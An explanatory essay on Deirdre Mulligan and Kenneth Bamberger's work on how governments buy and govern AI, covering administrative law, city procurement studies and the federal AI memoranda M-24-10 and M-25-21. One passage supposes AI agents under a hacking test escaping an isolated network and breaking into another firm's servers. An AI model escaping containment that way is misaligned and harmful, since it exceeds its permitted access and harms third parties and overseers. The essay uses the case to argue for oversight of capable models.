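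The other sign is that the agency has settled a question of values that neither the statute nor the science answers. In *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required "appropriate" fencing for dangerous animals, and an internal memorandum set the height at eight feet. Judge Richard Posner held that nobody could derive eight feet from the word "appropriate", so the department had made a new rule and needed to follow a proper procedure. Choosing one threshold over another is the same kind of decision, because a law requiring an agency to protect the public does not imply that a missed reoffender is worth five false alarms.

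Mulligan and Bamberger argue that where either sign is present, the agency must be able to give reasons. US courts set aside agency decisions that lack adequate reasons as "arbitrary and capricious". The agency has to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Courts have already applied this standard to decisions that resemble software design. In a 1990 case about carbon monoxide monitors in mines, a federal appeals court sent a decision back because the agency had considered the danger of missed alarms but ignored false ones. In 2007 the same court faulted an agency for not disclosing the method behind its model of crash risk among tired truck drivers. An agency that has never discussed its software's thresholds would do worse than either because it has no reasons to offer.

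Not every purchase needs this treatment. According to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, Mulligan and Bamberger distinguish systems that create policy for the public from inward-facing ones, such as software that monitors an agency's network. They insist on a record of reasoned deliberation but not on notice and comment in every case, since an agency can produce that record in other ways. This makes their argument easier to accept, because the exemption for contracts covers notice and comment but does not excuse an agency from having reasons.

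This is still an argument by analogy, since none of these cases involved machine learning and in each the agency had written the rule itself. A vendor or agency can also say that a score is only advice. Mulligan and Bamberger answer that courts look at whether staff treat a document as binding in practice, but a challenger would have to prove that they do. The Act applies only to federal agencies. Loomis's sentence came from a state court, and much of the software in *Procurement as Policy* belongs to states, counties and cities, where a challenger would need to find a similar rule in state law.

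### Is a general explanation enough?

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who study regulation, are more confident that machine learning fits within existing administrative law. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they argue that the law does not require anything close to total transparency, and that an agency can satisfy the duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. They expect technical advances to make algorithms easier to explain, and think that using them could make government more accurate and efficient, and perhaps more legitimate.

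Mulligan and Bamberger also think that publishing source code is neither sufficient nor always necessary. The disagreement is about what is left to explain after an agency has described how the system works. An agency using threshold A could truthfully report that its tool estimates the chance of re-arrest from age and criminal record and flags the top 300 people. That report would cover the tool's purpose, design and basic functioning but leave out the reason for flagging 300 people instead of 120, which Mulligan and Bamberger call a justification.

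Danielle Citron had warned that programmers of older government software distorted policy when they translated it into rules. A machine-learning system instead learns from an agency's past decisions, but it learns only their results, not the reasons for them. Mulligan and Bamberger compare this to two students who get the same answer to a mathematics problem, possibly by different methods, which nobody can check without seeing their working. Experts can change their practice the day after new research changes their views, while the software keeps optimizing for the goal its developers set.

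An ordinary agency could meet Coglianese and Lehr's standard, which is an advantage. If "design" includes the reasons for the main design choices, the two positions are nearly the same. If it doesn't, Mulligan and Bamberger seem to have the stronger argument about thresholds, because describing a choice doesn't explain why it was made. Many of the agencies in Brauneis and Goodman's study would fail either standard, because they had no record even of the software's purpose.

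### Who would do the work

Most agencies don't have staff who could question a vendor's model. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore want shared teams of experts that any agency can call on. They based this proposal on two teams from the Obama years. The US Digital Service (USDS), in the Executive Office of the President, recruited engineers and designers from outside government for limited periods. 18F, in the General Services Administration, helped other agencies build and buy software. Both also wrote guides that agencies could use on their own.

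The alternative is for each government to assemble its own experts, which has had mixed results. The organisation that allocates donated organs in the United States has done this well. Its specialist committees debate the allocation formulas, and the organisation publishes the factors and their weights. New York City set up a task force in 2018 to recommend how the city should review its automated systems. The next year, two members testified that the city had not yet identified a single system for the task force to examine.

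The Trump administration later repurposed one of the two federal teams that Mulligan and Bamberger admired and closed the other. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that renamed USDS the United States DOGE Service and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting campaign. The General Services Administration closed 18F on March 1, 2025. Neither team had a statute of its own, so the administration could do this without Congress. The case for pooling scarce expertise is as strong as before, but a team meant to question the government's software is fragile if the President can abolish or redirect it.

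The next remedy is the impact assessment, a documented study, made before or during use, of how a system may affect people's rights and interests. Since 2002 federal agencies have had to write one about privacy when they buy or develop systems that hold personal information. Bamberger and Mulligan had earlier compared how two departments did this for radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which can be read at a distance. Although both had the same legal duty, the Department of Homeland Security handled the technology responsibly, while the State Department left technical details, alternatives and risks out of its assessment. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that assessments work only when people with the right expertise write them, and that agencies should publish them so that outsiders can challenge them.

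They also want agencies to involve the public while a design can still change. Few people have an opinion about false positive rates in the abstract, but many would form one after using a prototype or simulation to move a threshold and see who gets flagged. But Abdu and colleagues found in the 2020 census that an agency can open up a technical design while leaving the value judgments behind it much less open. An agency that has bought a secret product is in a weaker position than the Census Bureau was, so inviting comment is unlikely to be enough unless the agency states plainly which policy choices are open.

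The final remedy is contestable design, which here means letting agency staff see and adjust the settings that involve policy choices. HunchLab, another program for predicting crime, let each community decide how much more it mattered to prevent a murder than a burglary. Mulligan and Bamberger would remove the default from settings like Rekognition's threshold, so that somebody has to choose a value. Staff also need prompting to check results that look normal. In research on software that reads mammograms, radiologists caught many of the false alarms because they examined the images the software had marked. They rarely re-examined the images it had not marked, so nearly all the cancers it missed went undetected.

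### How cities actually buy AI

These remedies assume that an agency knows it is buying an algorithm and can get answers from the seller. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions by interviewing 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in information technology or innovation departments. The researchers also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, contract templates and AI policies where they could get them.

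In a full purchase, a city publishes its requirements, scores the competing proposals and negotiates a contract. Cities often acquired AI tools without these steps. Employees could buy anything below a certain price with a government payment card, and some tools were free or donated. One city's pilot of a generative AI tool cost $5. Cities also "piggybacked" on contracts that another government had negotiated, usually without adding terms of their own. In other cases, a vendor added AI features to software the city already had.

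One procurement director explained that price limits exist to sort purchases by risk, on the theory that expensive purchases are the riskiest. This makes sense for school buses but works badly for software, because even a free transcription tool can send residents' private information to a company. In some cities, the employees responsible for overseeing AI did not know which tools their colleagues were using.

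Vendors were often unhelpful even when a city did ask questions. Some refused to describe their training data or give accuracy figures for different demographic groups, citing intellectual property. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could try a system, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. Answers did not always help either. A privacy specialist whose department requested performance statistics from vendors asked, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?"

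Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal procurement process, but nineteen interviews cannot establish that proportion. The researchers did not speak to vendors. They found cities through professional contacts, and their sample leans towards large ones. Smaller cities probably have fewer specialists, though, so the difficulties are unlikely to be less common there.

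The findings support Mulligan and Bamberger's account of the problem but complicate their solution. Their legal test does not depend on price, so an agency would still have to give reasons for using a free tool that decides who gets a benefit. But someone has to notice the tool first, and a review triggered by a formal purchase will miss it. Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review for this purpose. One ran its review through a central purchasing system that handled nearly everything, and an employee there was fairly confident of catching any AI system.

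Mulligan and Bamberger's five choices describe software that a vendor built for one job, such as predicting re-arrest, and are harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. If a caseworker uses a chatbot to summarise a family's file, its developer probably never made a decision about child welfare that the agency could examine. The agency then makes most of the policy by deciding what its staff may do with the summary. This is the fifth choice, and the one that an agency can make without the vendor's help.

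Reviewers also need the power to stop a purchase. In one city that required approval, a vendor told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, and the director rejected the product. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

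## What did Mulligan do in the White House, and what has lasted?

In February 2023 the Biden administration appointed Mulligan deputy US chief technology officer for policy in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science and technology. According to FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy*, the job included advising the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates AI research and policy across government. Mulligan later directed that office and served as principal deputy chief technology officer, until 2024. In March 2024, while Mulligan was working in the White House, the US government told its agencies to stop using AI that affected people's rights or safety unless it passed certain checks. Reviewers in some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had no such power.

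Mulligan's statements in these jobs are easier to document than Mulligan's influence on policy. In *Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan*, Mulligan (2024) told the State of the Net conference in February 2024 that the OSTP team was working with the Justice and Homeland Security departments on police use of facial recognition and predictive algorithms. Mulligan also praised draft rules for government AI for requiring real-world testing, "not just lab de-biasing". In an interview with the computing society ACM (2024), Mulligan said the team's core mission was to bring technologists into the highest levels of policymaking, partly because they can recognise when technology won't solve a problem. These are an official's accounts of the administration's own work, and they don't show who wrote which policies.

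In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (2025), Mulligan and Bamberger interpret the administration's AI policy through their four principles from 2018. They call this a retrospective analysis of some of the administration's actions and do not claim that their research drove the policy.

### From principles to duties

The policy began before Mulligan arrived, when OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The Blueprint was a white paper with no legal force. Its five principles were that automated systems should be safe and effective, not discriminate, protect privacy, come with notice and an explanation, and leave people a human alternative.

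*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces how much of this became binding on federal agencies. Friedler helped write the Blueprint. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told agencies to use their existing powers to deal with AI. It also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues binding guidance to agencies, to set minimum practices based partly on the Blueprint. In response, OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum usually known by its number, M-24-10.

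The memorandum applied to particular uses of AI in particular settings rather than to the systems themselves. An agency had to ask whether a use could significantly affect rights or safety, and whether the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action. For example, if an agency used AI to score benefit claims for possible fraud, the rules applied when a high score stopped the payment, but the agency could argue that they didn't when an investigator read every file and the score was one item in it. OMB also listed uses that it presumed to be covered, such as risk assessments in law enforcement. An agency's chief AI officer could exempt one of these only with a documented risk assessment. National security systems had separate rules.

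For each covered use, the agency had until December 1, 2024 to do the following or stop:

- Write an impact assessment setting out the expected benefit, the risks, and the source and quality of the data.
- Test the AI in conditions close to those of actual use. If the vendor kept the code secret, the agency could query the system and study the answers.
- Have someone who had not helped develop the system review the assessment and the test results.
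- Monitor the AI in use, repeat the test at least once a year, and train the staff who act on its output.
- Describe the use in plain language in a public inventory.

A footnote told agencies to choose a target variable that adequately represents the real-world outcome they want. The choice of target variable is one of the five choices that Mulligan and Bamberger identified in 2019.

Uses that affected rights carried further duties. One was to compare how well the AI performed for different demographic groups. In an invented example, a fraud-detection tool wrongly flags 90 of 9,000 honest claimants in a majority group (1%) and 80 of 1,000 in a minority group (8%). The overall rate is only 1.7%, so the agency would find the disparity only by measuring each group separately. The agency also had to consult affected communities, tell people when AI led to a decision against them, and offer a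 human appeal where practicable. In many cases it had to let people opt out of the AI, though not when the AI's only purpose was to detect fraud.

A chief AI officer could waive any of these duties if it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, and OMB could grant a one-year extension. The memorandum also stated that it created no rights for the public, so a claimant who never received a notice would have had little chance of suing under it.

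In September 2024 a companion memorandum, M-24-18, extended the scheme to purchasing. Agencies had to ensure that the AI they bought complied with M-24-10, and they had to obtain enough information and access to evaluate it. This is close to what Mulligan and Bamberger asked for in 2019.

Agencies also needed people who could do the testing, and federal hiring made them hard to recruit. Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a former deputy US chief technology officer, describes the case of Jack Cable, who beat 600 other researchers in a 2017 contest to find security flaws in Pentagon software. When Cable applied for a job at the Pentagon, a personnel officer who didn't understand the technical terms in the application rejected it and suggested selling computers at Best Buy for a few years.

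The executive order let agencies hire AI specialists more directly, and the administration had made over 200 hires by the end of July 2024. Official hiring guidance listed "values-driven design", an approach Mulligan had long studied, among the skills to look for. A plan to lend academic experts to agencies for short projects was not yet running when the administration ended.

### Risks, rights and who should regulate

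Mulligan and Bamberger use this record to argue against two common positions in debates about AI law. One is that legislators must choose between regulating risks and protecting rights.

Risk-based rules sort uses of AI by the likelihood and severity of harm and concentrate on the worst, as the EU's AI Act does. Rights-based rules set a minimum that everyone is owed, however small the risk. Mulligan and Bamberger think risk assessment works well for harms that are easy to measure but tends to neglect contested ones, such as the indignity of a decision that nobody can justify. Companies can also turn it into a routine that looks responsible and changes little. Under rights-based rules, rights can conflict, and somebody with democratic authority then has to decide between them.

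They favour having the law of each field define the rights and the tolerable level of risk, while technical bodies supply methods of measurement. Their main example is a rule that the Department of Health and Human Services published in May 2024 under the Affordable Care Act, which already banned discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes. The rule requires hospitals and insurers to take "reasonable steps" to identify and reduce discrimination from the decision tools they use, including AI.

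Suppose a hospital's software offers extra nursing visits to fewer disabled patients than medically need them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that could help the hospital find and measure the gap. But the framework is designed to let each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The health rule limits that freedom, because the department can take corrective action against a hospital that does nothing.

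This arrangement seems sensible where it is available. But the example is favourable, because Congress had already banned the discrimination and given a department the power to act. A field without such a law would have methods for measuring harm but no agreed standard to apply.

Others argue that the United States needs a single AI regulator. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain capability level. In January 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators called for a new agency to regulate digital markets, including AI. They warned that dividing oversight among many agencies would leave a "fragmented regulatory landscape" for very rich companies to exploit.

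Mulligan and Bamberger answer that aviation was a new industry when it got its own regulator, whereas AI is a method that existing industries use. A health regulator already knows what a wrongly denied treatment does to a patient, while a new AI agency would have to learn about the comparable harms in every field. They also expect a few wealthy companies with similar interests to gain influence over a specialised agency more easily than over one that deals with many industries.

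The argument about expertise is persuasive for hospitals and lenders. The argument about influence is weaker, because a small sector agency may also be too weak to resist a large AI company. The Biden administration partly addressed this problem by creating the AI Safety Institute within NIST, which tested advanced models and developed guidance but did not regulate. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The administration therefore centralised some technical expertise while leaving legal authority with the agencies.

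### Use cases and open models

Mulligan and Bamberger think the focus on use cases is an underappreciated change. A review of a use case has to consider the staff, the office rules and the people affected, as well as the technical parts that a system review typically examines. An accurate fraud score can still do harm if the agency stops payments months before it investigates, and testing only the software would miss this.

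They also think the notices and appeals in M-24-10 kept policy choices open to challenge after a system was in use. They acknowledge a warning from the law scholars Julie Cohen and Ari Waldman that impact assessments can become box-ticking that hides harmful conduct. They respond that assessments should focus on the people affected and involve them, but they offer no evidence of how agencies' assessments turned out. Agencies had only seven weeks between the December deadline and the change of government.

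Their last example is about models rather than uses. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has them can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. The executive order asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, whether the government should restrict the publication of weights for powerful models. Much of the debate had been about whether such models could help people with weapons or cyberattacks, but after public consultation the agency also considered research, competition and human rights. In July 2024 it recommended monitoring the risks without restricting publication, because there was too little evidence that open weights added enough danger to justify restrictions.

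Mulligan and Bamberger praise this as modest and restrained because the government avoided fixing one value in the technology. The public process is a good example of what they had called for. However, a government that imposes a restriction later can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied, so declining to regulate preserves its options only for models that nobody has released yet.

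### Can safeguards stop useful work?

The law professors Daniel Ho and Nicholas Bagley criticized the draft of M-24-10 as too broad in *Runaway bureaucracy could make common uses of AI worse, even mail delivery*, published in The Hill. The Postal Service has used a simple form of AI to read ZIP codes since 1965. Ho and Bagley argued that the draft, read literally, might require the agency to consult affected groups, explain how the machine read an envelope, and let people opt out.

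They agreed that some uses need safeguards, and mentioned Michigan, where faulty code led to false fraud accusations against 34,000 people claiming unemployment insurance. The final memorandum might not have covered a similar federal system, because it exempted software that only follows rules written by people.

Much of the complaint about the mail does not apply to the final text. It is hard to see how reading a ZIP code could significantly affect anyone's rights, and the duty to offer an opt-out applied only where practicable. But Pahlka objects that cautious officials don't use the flexibility a text gives them. Under a federal information security law, software teams should choose the relevant controls from a list of about 300. In practice, Pahlka reports, they routinely have to implement all of them, because each manager who signs off is safer insisting on everything. Pahlka also describes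 an official who told health researchers that certain programmes submitting data could not use "algorithms" at all, which would rule out basic mathematical analysis.

Pahlka expected the same to happen with consultation. Federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, by which time the technology would be out of date. M-24-10 allowed much quicker methods, such as watching people use the system or giving them a feedback form. An agency would take four years only if it chose the slowest route, but Pahlka argues that agencies often do.

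Delay also harms people. Pahlka (2024) told the Senate that one in six eligibility decisions for SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme, was substantively wrong, and that the share rose to 44% when procedural errors were included. A tool that halved these errors could do a lot of good, but people would go without that benefit while the tool waited to be assessed.

This objection is strong against applying every safeguard to every use, but weaker against requiring them for high-stakes decisions. Pahlka's evidence comes from other rules, because M-24-10 was six months old at the time of the essay. Pahlka also wants constraints on AI, and thinks skilled staff matter more than the wording of the rules. Mulligan and Bamberger likewise treat hiring as essential, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Without enough people who can tell a high-stakes use, such as a fraud score,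 from a low-stakes one, such as a ZIP-code reader, an agency is likely to either apply too many safeguards or treat them as paperwork.

### When the danger comes from the model

Assessing use cases works best when the harm comes from what someone is trying to do with the AI. But some dangers come from what a model can do, whatever its user intends. For example, a company might test its AI agents' hacking skills on an isolated network, only for the agents to find a way out and break into another firm's servers.

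The intended use is a test, so an assessment limited to people whose benefits, jobs or medical care depended on the result would identify nobody. The harm comes from what the agents can do, and no health or housing regulator is responsible for preventing it.

Mulligan and Bamberger could reply that the setting still matters, because the agents' permissions and the network's weak isolation are features of the deployment that a thorough review of a sociotechnical system would include. That is a fair answer about method, but it doesn't identify a regulator with the authority to inspect a company's internal tests. A case like this supports having a specialised body oversee the most capable models, but not having the same body oversee hospital software.

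The Biden administration had started to regulate models directly. It proposed a rule requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and it restricted exports of advanced chips and some model weights. Mulligan and Bamberger mention these measures in a footnote but leave them out of their analysis. Their three examples therefore make the administration's approach look more focused on use cases than it was.

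### What survived the change of government

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered OMB to revise its memoranda. On April 3 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. Friedler and Selbst compared the two and found more continuity than they expected, although the text had shrunk from about 14,700 words to 9,700.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
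| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered uses | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One "high-impact" category of similar scope |
| Stop uses that fail the minimum practices | Yes | Yes |
| Chief AI officers and public inventories | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment with independent review | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring and staff training | Yes | Yes |
| Human appeal | Yes | Yes |
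| Public feedback | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |
| Specific duty to assess and reduce discrimination | Yes | No, only general checks that include possible breaches of civil-rights law |
| Notice to people after an adverse decision | Yes | No |
| Option to choose a human instead | Where practicable | No |

OMB also removed election systems and many educational uses from its list of uses presumed to be covered. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", which may conflict with their job of stopping unsafe uses.

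The loss of notice matters most for contestability. The older memorandum required the agency to tell people when software contributed to refusing them a benefit. Without that notice, a person can still appeal, but may never question the software because they may not know it was involved.

The policy continued partly because Congress had passed laws in 2020 and 2022 requiring OMB to issue guidance on government AI. The US Digital Service and 18F had no such protection. Friedler and Selbst may be inclined to see a lasting legacy because Friedler helped create the original policy, but readers can check their comparison against the texts. Comparing the texts doesn't show whether agencies carry out the duties as seriously as before.

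The rules on buying AI changed in a similar way. M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), replaced M-24-18 and puts more emphasis on competition and avoiding dependence on one vendor. Contracts for high-impact uses must still comply with the minimum practices. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

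The AI Safety Institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its agenda.

Mulligan returned to Berkeley after leaving the White House, and in December 2025 took a seat on the California Innovation Council.
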